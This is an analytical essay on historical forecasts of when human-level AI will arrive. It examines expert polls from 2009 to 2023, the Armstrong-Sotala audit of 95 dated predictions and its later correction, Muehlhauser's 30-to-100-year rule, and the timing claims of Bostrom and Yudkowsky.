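*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of a far more hopeful group, 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for researchers who wanted to build general AI. The survey covered several milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. When some respondents asked how long the conversation would last, the interviewers told them to assume an hour, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. The median respondent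 gave a 50% chance of a machine passing by 2040. The corresponding dates were 2030 for doing as well as a third-grade child and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize.

The respondents disagreed about the order of these milestones. One thought Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its mental superiority. When the respondents were asked to imagine funding of up to $100 billion a year, their dates moved by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that some thought so much money would slow the work down. Yudkowsky had thought in 2001 that $100 million a year would give him a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005.

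Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled the audience of an FHI conference in Oxford in January 2011 and got 35 replies, from about 41% of those present. They asked when a machine would be able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

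Alexander Kruel put a similar question to 37 people in interviews that he began in 2011. He asked only about a machine roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Such a machine might arrive earlier than one that also has social skills. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), only 20 of the 37 gave a full set of years. One interviewee, Pat Hayes, did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion. The medians leave out people who reject the question, because they give no years.

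Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these polls, in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it put some people off, and defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, respondents picked years from 2012 to 5000 or ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses, a response rate of 31%. The table gives the median years from all the polls that asked for probabilities.

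| Who answered | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviewees | 20 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: two AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
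| Müller and Bostrom: the 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Other accounts give different figures for the 100 most-cited researchers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, in a table credited to Bostrom's 2014 book. Those are the medians for all four groups combined, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. Müller and Bostrom's own paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 in two separate tables. The error puts the most-cited researchers' 50% date ten years too early.

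### Who was asked, and who replied

The 50% dates in the table all fall between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* attributed this apparent agreement mostly to people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions. It still counted the agreement as some evidence of accuracy, since wildly different dates would have shown that polls are unreliable.

The samples also leaned towards enthusiasts. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, and they may underestimate how long their own projects will take. But they may also know the most about it, so their optimism may be justified. When AI Impacts sorted Kruel's interviewees by field, those who worked on AGI had a median of 2031 and the other AI researchers had a median of 2062. Kruel had asked everyone much the same question, so his overall median of 2035 depends heavily on how many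 people in each group gave him estimates.

Müller and Bostrom's combined figures have the same weakness. People at the two AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses. Their 50% date was 2040, the same as the combined date, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Another 43 responses came from people who had attended a conference that Müller organised.

People who thought the subject foolish had little reason to reply to the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI since at least the 1970s, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out what such people believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. Their dates were no later overall than those of the other respondents, but three people are far too few to show what non-respondents believed, and they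 may not resemble the people who still didn't answer.

Müller and Bostrom also left out the "never" answers when they calculated the medians. This hardly affects the 10% date, but 28 responses (16.5%) gave "never" for the 90% date. If those count as later than any year, the median 90% date moves past 2075.

Other pressures worked in the opposite direction. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson thought his colleagues remembered the field's failed promises and protected their respectability by concentrating on modest goals, which could lead them to give later dates than they believed. Muehlhauser, reviewing the polls in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, thought only the group of 100 most-cited researchers avoided the main sampling problems. That group was chosen by an objective criterion and was made up of AI scientists who mostly did not work on AGI, but 71 of them had not replied.

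Robin Hanson got a very different answer by asking about past progress. Over several years, he asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half said between 5% and 10% of the way, and nearly all the rest said less than 10%. At 10% every twenty years, a subfield would need 200 years to cover the full distance. Hanson's sample was tiny and informal, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that a larger 2016 poll using the same approach did not appear to imply such long delays. Still, the same expert could answer "2050" when Müller and Bostrom asked for a date and "about 5%" when Hanson asked about past progress, without noticing that the answers conflict.

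### Disagreement is not the same as doubt

The years in the table look like one person's timing distribution, but each column is a separate median. An invented poll of three people shows what can go wrong:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Ben | 2050 | 2055 | 2060 |
| Cara | 2090 | 2095 | 2100 |
| Median | 2050 | 2055 | 2060 |

The pollster would report a range of ten years, although the best guesses are seventy years apart. Someone who trusted all three equally and averaged their probabilities would get a range from about 2022 to 2098. If each of the three had instead given the same dates, 2020, 2055 and 2150, the reported range would be 130 years wide because they shared the same uncertainty. The width of the reported range therefore doesn't measure how much people disagree.

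Sandberg and Bostrom published enough detail to separate disagreement between respondents from each respondent's own uncertainty. The middle half of respondents gave dates between 2040 and 2080 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, a range of forty years. The median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 122 years apart, which suggests that most of the spread came from uncertainty within each person's answer. Three people put the chance that such a machine would ever exist between 50% and 90%, and two implied that it was impossible.

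That was the only group in the table with a range wider than a century. The other groups' ranges were 43 to 73 years wide, so anyone who adopted the experts' medians would usually have had a narrower forecast than those MIRI and Bostrom published. Bostrom, who ran two of the polls, thought respondents gave late dates too little probability.

### An audit of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala looked at dates that people had volunteered. For MIRI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which included a date for its arrival.

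Armstrong used the midpoint of a range, the median answer in a poll, and, where an author gave one, the year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or for AI slightly below human level, he used that date uncorrected because the collection contained about as many of each. The resulting list leaves out how confident each person was.

Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well, since people with similar training who reach opposite conclusions can't all have real insight.

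They then tested two popular explanations. One was Kelly's suspicion, which he called the Maes-Garreau law, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years of that date. If the 55 had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the predictors' expected deaths, about nine would have fallen that close by chance, so the result gives the law little support.

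The other explanation was that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is near enough to be exciting and far enough that nobody will hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They found much the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them made before AI research lost funding and prestige in the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s.

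Muehlhauser later offered a less cynical reason for such clusters. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that ten years is too soon, because they see no path to it, and that ruling it out for fifty years would be overconfident. They will therefore name a date between those limits, whatever decade they are asked in. Muehlhauser estimated by eye that the median forecast had moved about one year later with each passing year.

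### Why experience might not help

Armstrong and Sotala had expected a poor result because of psychological research by James Shanteau (1992) and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) on which features of a task allow people to become good at it. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. They tend to do badly at unique tasks with no feedback.

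A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day, and after a few hundred forecasts knows whether it rains on seven out of ten such days. An AI researcher who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 may have decades of experience but has not seen forecasts like that one come true or fail. That experience improves the researcher's knowledge of algorithms, but not necessarily the accuracy of the predicted dates.

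Sandberg and Bostrom's questionnaire included one question whose answer would soon be known. A month before IBM's computer Watson played the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy*, they asked how likely it was to win. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. A single result can't show whether 64.5% was a good estimate, but someone who answered many such questions could learn how far to trust their own estimates.

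Armstrong and Sotala drew on Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasters to suggest that, when experts disagree, more weight should go to those who stay close to the evidence and don't hold rigidly to one theory. They also recommended using models, since studies had found that a simple formula often outperforms the experts whose criteria it uses.

This research shows that AI dates are the kind of thing experts predict badly, but it doesn't measure how badly. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, made this point in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, her notes for an online discussion of Bostrom's book. The list of unfavourable features gives no error in years, so a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to add ten years or a hundred to a range.

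Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, moved from counting dates to studying five cases:

- the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop;
- Dreyfus's attack on AI research;
- John Searle's "Chinese room" argument that running a program is not enough for understanding;
- Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*;
- Steve Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs would tend to develop certain drives, whatever their designers wanted.

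They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than unaided judgement, and that every type of prediction needs more uncertainty. Searle and Omohundro were arguing about what machines could be or do, not when they would arrive, so the cases are better evidence of general overconfidence than of any particular range of years. The cases were also famous, and a prediction may become famous because it was unusually bold.

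### The spreadsheet error

One of the audit's main findings turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert, but did have one for how each person had reached their date. The entry "expert authority" appeared 62 times in that column, exactly the number of experts in the audit.

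Armstrong and Sotala compared predictions that rested on expert intuition with predictions that rested on anything else. Kurzweil, Moravec, I. J. Good and two others were in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while Bostrom counted as an expert. With the groups sorted this way, it isn't surprising that their predictions looked alike.

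In his post *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. He thought the overall conclusion still stood because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the error did not affect the research on expertise.

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned up the collection. It removed duplicates, poll results, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some that were missing, which left 65. It also sorted people by what they worked on. The corrected findings compare with the original ones as follows:

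| Claim from 2012 | After the corrections |
|---|---|
| Experts and non-experts give similar dates | The evidence is gone. Since 2000, AGI researchers had a median of 2033, other AI researchers 2051, and people outside AI and futurism 2101. |
| Predictions cluster about twenty years ahead | Weaker, and uneven. Armstrong recounted and found 54% of AGI researchers' predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, but only 27% of other AI researchers' and 13% of outsiders'. |
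| People do not time AI to their own deaths | Stands. Age and the predicted wait for AI were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.017). |
| Predictions disagree widely | Stands. |
| Recent predictions resemble old ones | Partly stands. People predicted similar waits before and after 2000, but the six predictions from before 1980 were all unusually short. |

The new differences between groups are based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six outsiders. They also don't show which group was right. AGI researchers might expect AI sooner because they understand it better, or because optimists are more likely to enter the field.

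AI Impacts also compared these public statements with the polls. In about half of the comparisons, poll respondents gave dates around ten years later than similar people who had volunteered predictions. We would expect this if people who predict earlier dates are keener to publish them.

All six of the pre-1980 predictions in the collection put AI less than thirty years away. But in 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists who worked in or near the field, and many expected it to take longer. Müller and Bostrom print his results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 expected human-level AI within twenty years, 19 chose fifty years, and 25 chose longer. The common belief that early AI researchers all expected success soon seems to come from the few who said so in print.

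### Good reasons for width, few for a centre

These findings do not show when human-level AI will arrive. It had not arrived by 2012, so the 15 failed predictions were simply the ones whose dates had passed, and later predictions could not yet have failed. The failures show that people had often been too confident about near dates, but the same 15 predictions would have failed whether AI was ten years away or two hundred.

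Grace thought the century-wide spread of dates strongly suggested that many individual forecasts were wrong, but not that the forecasts were uninformative as a group. If many people guess the number of beans in a jar, most will be wrong, but the middle guess may still be close. This works only if people make different mistakes. Muehlhauser suspected that the hardware projections of Moravec and Kurzweil had influenced many of the experts. If so, a mistake in those projections would have shifted the middle forecast too.

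He also found that about 70% of the collected predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees. So when MIRI cited the audit in 2013 as a reason for caution, it was relying partly on a record of its own circle's early forecasts.

The audit gave forecasters good reason to distrust a fifteen-year range such as Yudkowsky's, but no reason to center a wider range on 2050 rather than 2100. In 2016, for example, Muehlhauser was 70% confident that AI was between 10 and 120 years away, and he said his confidence in the lower limit came partly from a gut feeling about how much current systems still lacked.

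Later polls reached many more people, but the answers still depended on how the question was worded. In the 2016 poll, researchers gave median dates of 2056 or later when asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was framed around the automation of particular occupations, the median was at least 2106. The 2023 poll drew 1,714 responses, and AI Impacts lists its medians as 2027, 2047 and 2186 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 50% date in the 2022 poll was 2060.

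## The ranges published by MIRI and Bostrom, 2012 to 2014

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers at MIRI and FHI made four statements about timing that allowed for a much wider range of arrival dates than Yudkowsky's 2001 forecasts. Only one is a range with a probability attached, and Armstrong gave it off the cuff when answering an audience question. The others are a claim about a single deadline, a pair of bounds, and a few sentences in which Bostrom mostly avoided numbers.

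### A deadline of 2100

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed that there was "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, but they gave no figure for it. A reader could take "substantial" to mean 20% or 80%. The claim also doesn't distinguish between earlier and later dates in the 88 years to 2100. Someone who was sure that AI would arrive in 2020 could agree with it, and so could someone who gave AI a one in three chance of arriving in the 2090s and no chance before then.

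They did not need a more precise date for their argument. They combined this claim with two others, that an intelligence explosion would probably follow human-level AI and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, and concluded that people should try to raise the odds of a controlled one. To use invented numbers, if AI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2100, an explosion then has a 50% chance of following, and that explosion has a 20% chance of going badly, the chance of a catastrophe from AI built this century is 3%. That is high enough to justify a lot of work, and it would not change if the most likely year moved from 2040 to 2080, as long as the chance of arrival before 2100 stayed at 30%.

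They also warned that anyone's gut feeling about when AI will arrive is probably wrong, and MIRI repeated the warning in its 2013 article on timing.

### Armstrong's 5 to 100 years

Armstrong gave a talk on his and Sotala's audit of old predictions at the Singularity Summit in 2012. MIRI's list of the talks, *Singularity Summit*, also names Vinge and Daniel Kahneman as speakers that year. Armstrong urged the audience to increase their uncertainty, and someone asked whether he meant that they should expect AI later. He answered that the uncertainty should grow in both directions, because a crucial insight might arrive the next day. The audience laughed when he gave his own estimate, which he said he had not fully formalised: "my current 80 percent estimate is something like 5 to 100 years".

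Counted from 2012, Armstrong's range runs from 2017 to 2112. He did not give a median. If he meant to leave 10% of the probability at each end, a constant chance of about 2.2% a year would produce almost the same range. The cumulative probability would reach 10% after a little under five years, 50% after 31 and 90% after about 103. Someone who thought the missing insight had the same chance of turning up each year until it was found could therefore have arrived at roughly this range, though Armstrong did not say he had worked it out that way.

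In the talk, Armstrong gave two reasons for such a wide range. The first was a distinction he and his colleagues at FHI drew between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that will get done if enough people keep at it for long enough. A studio can estimate how long the next Michael Bay film will take by looking at earlier films. Nobody can estimate the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that way, because it depends on an insight. Armstrong thought many AI forecasters were predicting an insight but presenting it as grind. He told another questioner there was a strong case that AI was short of insights, not of people with an economic reason to build it.

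Whole brain emulation came closest to grind, since researchers could divide it into scanning a brain, building a model and running the model on a computer. Armstrong considered forecasts of emulation the best available, but when Sandberg simulated its arrival under three scenarios, the dates spread over the entire century. Armstrong argued that if the best forecasts were uncertain by about a hundred years, most others should be at least as uncertain.

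That argument works for the early end of a range but is weaker for the late end. An emulated brain would itself be a human-level machine, so the first human-level AI can't arrive later than emulation. Someone who accepted a 90% chance of emulation by 2110 would have to give human-level AI of some kind at least a 90% chance by then.

Armstrong's second reason was that experts contradicted one another. A forecaster who insists on 2040 is claiming that everyone who named another date is wrong, and Armstrong thought this would take extraordinary evidence. A forecaster with a wider range contradicts fewer people. Armstrong's own range fits the audit in this respect, since only about seven of its 95 dates fell after 2100. But a range chosen to include other people's guesses mostly reflects how much they disagree, and it can still miss the true date if they all share a mistaken assumption.

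Armstrong also summarised the talk on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, where he wrote that readers had every reason to think that a very confident prediction of a date was "completely wrong". He told the Summit audience that their own guesses were probably as good as an expert's, "which is bad".

### How Muehlhauser reached his rule

Muehlhauser published "When Will AI Be Created?" for MIRI in May 2013, after several commentators had given their own estimates. The journalist Kevin Drum expected machines as smart as humans by 2040, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi expected them to do a very significant fraction of human work by 2045. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested a few thousand years. Muehlhauser noted that people needed to start work on making AI safe if it was likely within decades, but could attend to other problems if it was thousands of years away.

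Muehlhauser looked first at expert opinion and put little weight on most of the surveys because AI enthusiasts were over-represented in them. He thought Michie's poll of the early 1970s was more representative and that its respondents had done "pretty well", since their most common answer was more than fifty years. That assessment was generous, since 18 of the 62 respondents had expected success within twenty years. He did recognize that the correct answer was of little use, because "more than fifty years" could mean several decades or several thousand years.

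He then looked for a trend to extrapolate and found none that would show when human-level AI had arrived. Even a good trend might not continue, because any of eight developments could change the pace of research:

| Development | Effect on AI's arrival | His comments |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law ends | Later | Processors stopped gaining speed in the old way in 2004, and parallel chips are harder to program. Computing power per dollar had kept improving so far. |
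| The easy discoveries run out | Later | In some fields each discovery takes more work than the one before. |
| Society collapses | Later | A political, economic, technological or natural disaster could all but stop research. |
| People become unwilling to build AI | Later | The philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter thought this the most likely cause of delay. |
| Neuroscientists make a breakthrough | Earlier | New tools might reveal the brain's algorithms, which AI researchers could then copy. |
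| Scientists enhance their own abilities | Earlier | They might use drugs, brain implants or genetic selection. |
| Quantum computers become practical | Perhaps earlier | They would probably give dramatic speedups only on particular tasks, such as searching an unsorted database. |
| Governments start to race | Earlier | A public demonstration could do for AI what Sputnik did for space flight in 1957. |

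Muehlhauser did not estimate how likely any of these developments was or how many years it would add or remove. He also had doubts about the last one, pointing out in a footnote that the United States did not press its advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons, so governments may not always seize the lead that a new technology offers.

Four of the eight items on the list would delay AI and four might hasten it, but their effects need not cancel out. If AI would otherwise take forty years, the four that hasten it can bring it forward by at most forty years, whereas a collapse of society could add centuries. The list therefore supports a range with a long tail, but it gives no reason to mark off the range at 30 and 100 years. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had not spelled out his reasoning in detail.

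### What the rule permits

He concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. His threshold for confidence was "Let's say 70%". A forecaster must therefore give more than a 30% chance that AI takes longer than 30 years, and more than a 30% chance that it arrives within 100. The second requirement is close to Muehlhauser and Salamon's "substantial chance" before 2100, but it specifies a number.

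Muehlhauser wrote that this statement admitted his inability to predict AI but also constrained his probability distribution "quite a lot". The simplest way to test that is to suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it has not yet arrived:

| Chance each year | Arrival within 30 years | Arrival within 100 years | Median wait | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 18% | 346 years | No |
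| 0.36% | 10% | 30.3% | 192 years | Barely |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 69 years | Yes |
| 2% | 45% | 87% | 34 years | Yes |
| 3.9% | 69.7% | 98% | 17 years | Barely |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | 14 years | No |

Any yearly chance from about 0.36% to just under 4% passes, so the median wait can be anything from about 17 to 194 years. Counted from 2013, the median year can fall anywhere from 2030 to 2207. A lognormal curve with a sigma of 1 gives a similar range of median waits, from about 18 to 169 years. Even among smooth curves of a fixed shape, the longest permitted median wait is about ten times the shortest.

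The rule permits still more forecasts if the probability distribution can take any shape. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive on 1 January 2060 passes, because that date is between 30 and 100 years after 2013. Someone who gives AI a 69% chance of arriving next year and a 31% chance of never arriving also passes, since 69% is below the 70% limit for 30 years and above the 30% minimum for 100. A forecast with a 31% chance of AI within the century and a 69% chance that it never arrives passes too.

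The rule therefore limits confidence in only two claims, so someone could follow it and still be certain of a date in the seventy years between them. Armstrong's range does limit that confidence, because anyone who gives AI an 80% chance of arriving in 5 to 100 years has to leave 20% outside that range.

Another way to measure the constraint is to reduce each forecast to two numbers, the chance of arrival within 30 years and the chance within 100, which can't be smaller. The rule permits 82% of the possible pairs. Counting every pair equally is arbitrary, since few people hold the stranger ones, but "quite a lot" is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes less than a fifth of them.

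The threshold matters as much as the years. A 50% threshold would require a median between 30 and 100 years away, which would be a real forecast. A 90% threshold would permit medians from 9 to 658 years away, assuming a constant yearly chance of AI arriving. Muehlhauser gave no argument for choosing 70%.

His case was stronger if he meant the opinions people actually held. The rule excludes Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years, if someone holds it with confidence. It also excludes the curve that MIRI's founder gave in 2001, which probably put the chance of AI arriving in the following twenty years above 90%. The median answers in all the expert polls pass, whatever smooth curve is drawn through them. So the rule excluded the two positions that would have settled what to do, but almost no one in between had to change their estimate.

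Muehlhauser wanted to go further than what he called a declaration of ignorance. He relayed three recommendations from the forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock: make numerical predictions that others can score, name signposts that would show which scenario was unfolding, and average many people's forecasts. His own rule does not meet the first recommendation, because no arrival date could prove it wrong.

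It was also hard to know which advances would mean that AI was near. In 1976 I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligent machines. Muehlhauser thought readers might laugh at this, but asked how obviously wrong it had been at the time.

### Timing in *Superintelligence*

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that his argument did not assume that a breakthrough was near or that anyone could predict its date precisely. He thought it "somewhat likely" that one would come this century. He also wrote that he had placed each "possibly" and "probably" in the book deliberately, so he presumably chose "somewhat likely" with care. The phrase suggests a probability above one half, though perhaps not far above.

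In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people since the 1940s had often expected intelligent machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had slipped by a year every year. He called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. It is near enough to attract attention, but far enough away that several breakthroughs, still only vaguely imaginable, could have happened by then. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment if the prediction fails.

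By contrast, Bostrom wrote, a technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually already in limited use, and one that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2001 fails this test badly, because he expected a seed AI in seven to nine years and had only a design for one. Seven to nine years is also well short of twenty, so the sweet spot does not explain his forecast, the boldest in Bostrom's circle.

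The sweet spot explains why people might say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, so it can't show that AI is further away than they think. Bostrom wrote that earlier forecasters had underestimated the technical difficulties, but that this left open how great the difficulties were. He added that problems that look hopeless sometimes have simple solutions, though he thought the reverse was probably more common.

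The combined medians of the expert polls were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Bostrom thought they put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2075 "or even 2100" seemed too low to him, even assuming that science continued without major disruption. His own 90% date was therefore later than 2100, at least 86 years after the book came out, but he gave no date for 50%.

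Bostrom also quoted Nils Nilsson's forecast, which gave a 10% chance that AI would arrive by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. He considered it quite representative of expert opinion, but it leaves a 10% chance that AI will not have arrived by 2100, which he had called too low.

The polls' earlier dates partly support his view. In 2013, the 10% date was 9 years away and the 50% date was 27 years away, three times as far. If the experts were equally likely to be wrong by a factor of three in the other direction, the 90% date would be 81 years away, in 2094 rather than 2075. This calculation assumes a lognormal curve, and the resulting date is still before 2100.

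Bostrom's stated reason was the poor record of AI researchers. They had sometimes overestimated the difficulty of a problem, as with chess, which turned out to need only fairly simple programs. But they more often underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world, and overestimated their own favourite projects. Overestimating a favourite project fairly describes Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, which relied mainly on his confidence in his own design.

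Bostrom drew only what he called a "weak conclusion" from the polls, that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. Estimates of 10% by 2025, 45% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 fit this conclusion, as do estimates of 20%, 60% and 85% for the same years. It is also consistent with his 2008 statement that superintelligence was less than 50% likely by 2033, and nothing in the chapter shows that his central estimate had changed since then.

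### Which of the book's arguments need a date

A reviewer, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, wrote that the book deals with "the aftermath" of AI's arrival. Most of its arguments do start from that point. In the fourth chapter Bostrom separates the difficulty of reaching human level, which determines when a takeoff begins, from the difficulty of going further, which determines how fast it is. He expresses the speed as a ratio:

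rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is how much skilled effort goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither depends on the calendar year, so Bostrom could argue that a takeoff would probably be explosive while staying vague about when it would start.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a long delay makes the takeoff faster. If programmers lack only one insight and take a long time to find it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it once they do. In another, a machine reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It might be roughly equal to a human overall, then surpass humans after spending a few weeks reading the whole Library of Congress.

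Bostrom's model of an AI race does not need a date either, because the teams only need to know that they have rivals. Any effort a team spends on safety slows it down. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each team ends up taking none. In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and also when the teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Yudkowsky's race in 1999, by contrast, was between AI and nanotechnology, and he needed a date for each to know how fast to work.

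The case for starting safety research early depends on whether that research will take longer than building AI, not on AI arriving in a particular year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who search for an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl as a helper. A few stay behind to work out how to tame one, afraid that the others will return before they succeed. They need to know whether taming an owl takes longer than finding an egg.

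Suppose, as an invented example, that making AI safe takes forty years of work. A group that starts now will be too late if AI arrives within forty years, and one that waits thirty years will be too late if it arrives within seventy. If the chance of AI arriving is 2% every year, waiting raises the risk of being too late from 55% to 76%. With a 1% chance, the risk rises from 33% to 51%.

The median waits in those two cases are 34 and 69 years, but the delay lowers the chance of finishing the work before AI arrives by similar amounts, 20 and 17 percentage points. Across all the constant yearly chances that Muehlhauser's rule permits, the drop is between 9 and 20 points. A person who accepted these assumptions could decide to start work without narrowing the date further. The argument fails only for someone who is confident that AI is centuries away, or too close for forty years of work to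 be finished in time.

Bostrom's advice on cooperation depends more on how near AI is. He thought rival projects should agree early to share the benefits, while nobody could tell which would win, because the leader would have less reason to agree later. But he doubted that countries could set up a formal worldwide collaboration before many more people took superintelligence seriously and could see a clear path to it. A joint project would also need extremely tight security, which he thought better surveillance and lie detection might make possible later in the century. Cooperation might also speed up the research.

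Bostrom therefore proposed only a moral norm for the time being, that people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. A company could adopt it by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone. This is sensible advice if the norm has decades to take hold, but it would have little time to do so if AI were two years away.

### The remark of 2025

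By about May 2025, when Adam Ford interviewed him, Bostrom held that nobody could rule out superintelligence arriving within a year or two (Lifeboat Foundation, *From Superintelligence to Deep Utopia*, 2025). This can look like a reversal, because in 2014 he had complained that experts gave too little probability to dates after 2075.

The two statements are compatible because they concern opposite ends of the distribution. A person can give AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 15% chance of arriving after 2100. "Cannot rule out" is also a weak claim. Armstrong's 2012 range, read as a constant 2.2% chance a year, already implied about a 4% chance of AI arriving within two years.

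Bostrom also wrote in the book that AI might arrive suddenly. He said that researchers working on brain emulation would pass a visible milestone, the emulation of an insect's brain, from which they could estimate how much work remained. The path to AI might have no such milestone, and researchers might seem lost in dense jungle until an unexpected breakthrough showed that they were only a few steps from the end.

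Still, he probably did raise his estimate of the chance that AI would arrive soon. By his own guideline, a technology that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably exists already as a prototype. In 2014 he described essentially all the AI systems in use as narrow, so he had reason to think AI very unlikely to arrive within two years. By early 2025 one kind of model could write, program and answer questions on most subjects, and METR found that the best models completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, so his guideline no longer counted so strongly against a near date.

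Most likely, he applied the same approach to new evidence, and the early end of his range moved closer. It is unknown how far the middle moved, since he gave no median in either the book or the remark.

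## Refusing to give a date, and the estimates behind the refusals

Bostrom's book gave no median year, and Muehlhauser's rule contained no best guess. Yudkowsky was blunter and said he did not know when AI would arrive, though he had a median year in mind and sometimes shared it.

### What he told people from 2009 to 2011

In 2009 Yudkowsky recorded a video conversation with Scott Aaronson, who thought AI might take a few thousand years. In MIRI's version of one of Yudkowsky's questions, he says it seems "pretty obvious" that in the next one to ten decades people will build an AI smart enough to improve itself. That gives a range of 2019 to 2109, about as wide as the one Armstrong offered three years later, but Yudkowsky attached no probability to it.

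The mathematician John Baez interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2010 and published the conversation in 2011. Baez was deciding whether to work on environmental problems, and wanted to know if AI might come too late to help with them. Yudkowsky answered that he had no idea when AI would arrive, but would be "genuinely and deeply shocked" if it took another century, unless civilisation collapsed first. He said that if somebody worked out a median from how he divided his planning between earlier and later dates, it would probably be something like 2030.

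So he gave Baez a refusal, a rough upper limit and a median in the same answer. When he later described this answer in a discussion on Baez's blog, he mentioned only the refusal, saying he had had "no logical way of knowing" the timescale and had been reluctant to make one up. Anyone who read only the later remark would have thought he had no estimate.

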